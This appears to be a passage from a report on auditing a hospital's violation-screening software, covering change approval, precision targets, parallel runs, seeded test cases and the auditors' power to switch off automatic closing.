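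Hoang's checklist has a similar control. Every change to a rule or model needs a ticket and approval before it takes effect, and staff must have practised restoring the old version within the past six months. But some of the checklist's example targets need adjusting. Hoang suggests a precision of at least 60%. If the illustrative hospital caught 80 violations a month, it could have only 53 false positives, a rate of about 0.005%, which is nearly a hundred times lower than its present 0.5%. A manager who had to meet that target would probably raise the cut-off so far that the software caught few violations.

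The hospital's internal auditors should check the screening software, because they neither bought it nor depend on it to reduce their workload. New software first runs alongside the old for three months, without affecting anyone, while the auditors compare what each one flags. Hoang recommends a review of false alarms and missed violations within 90 days of launch and every year after that. The auditors choose the seeded cases and hide the answers from the supplier and the reviewers. They also examine a sample of automatic closures, pauses and emails each month, and report directly to the board's audit committee.

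The auditors also need the power to turn off automatic closing the same day if the software closes a seeded violation that it should have sent to a reviewer. Reviewers then handle the flags themselves, strongest first, until the lead reviewer has found the fault and the Caldicott Guardian has approved the repair.
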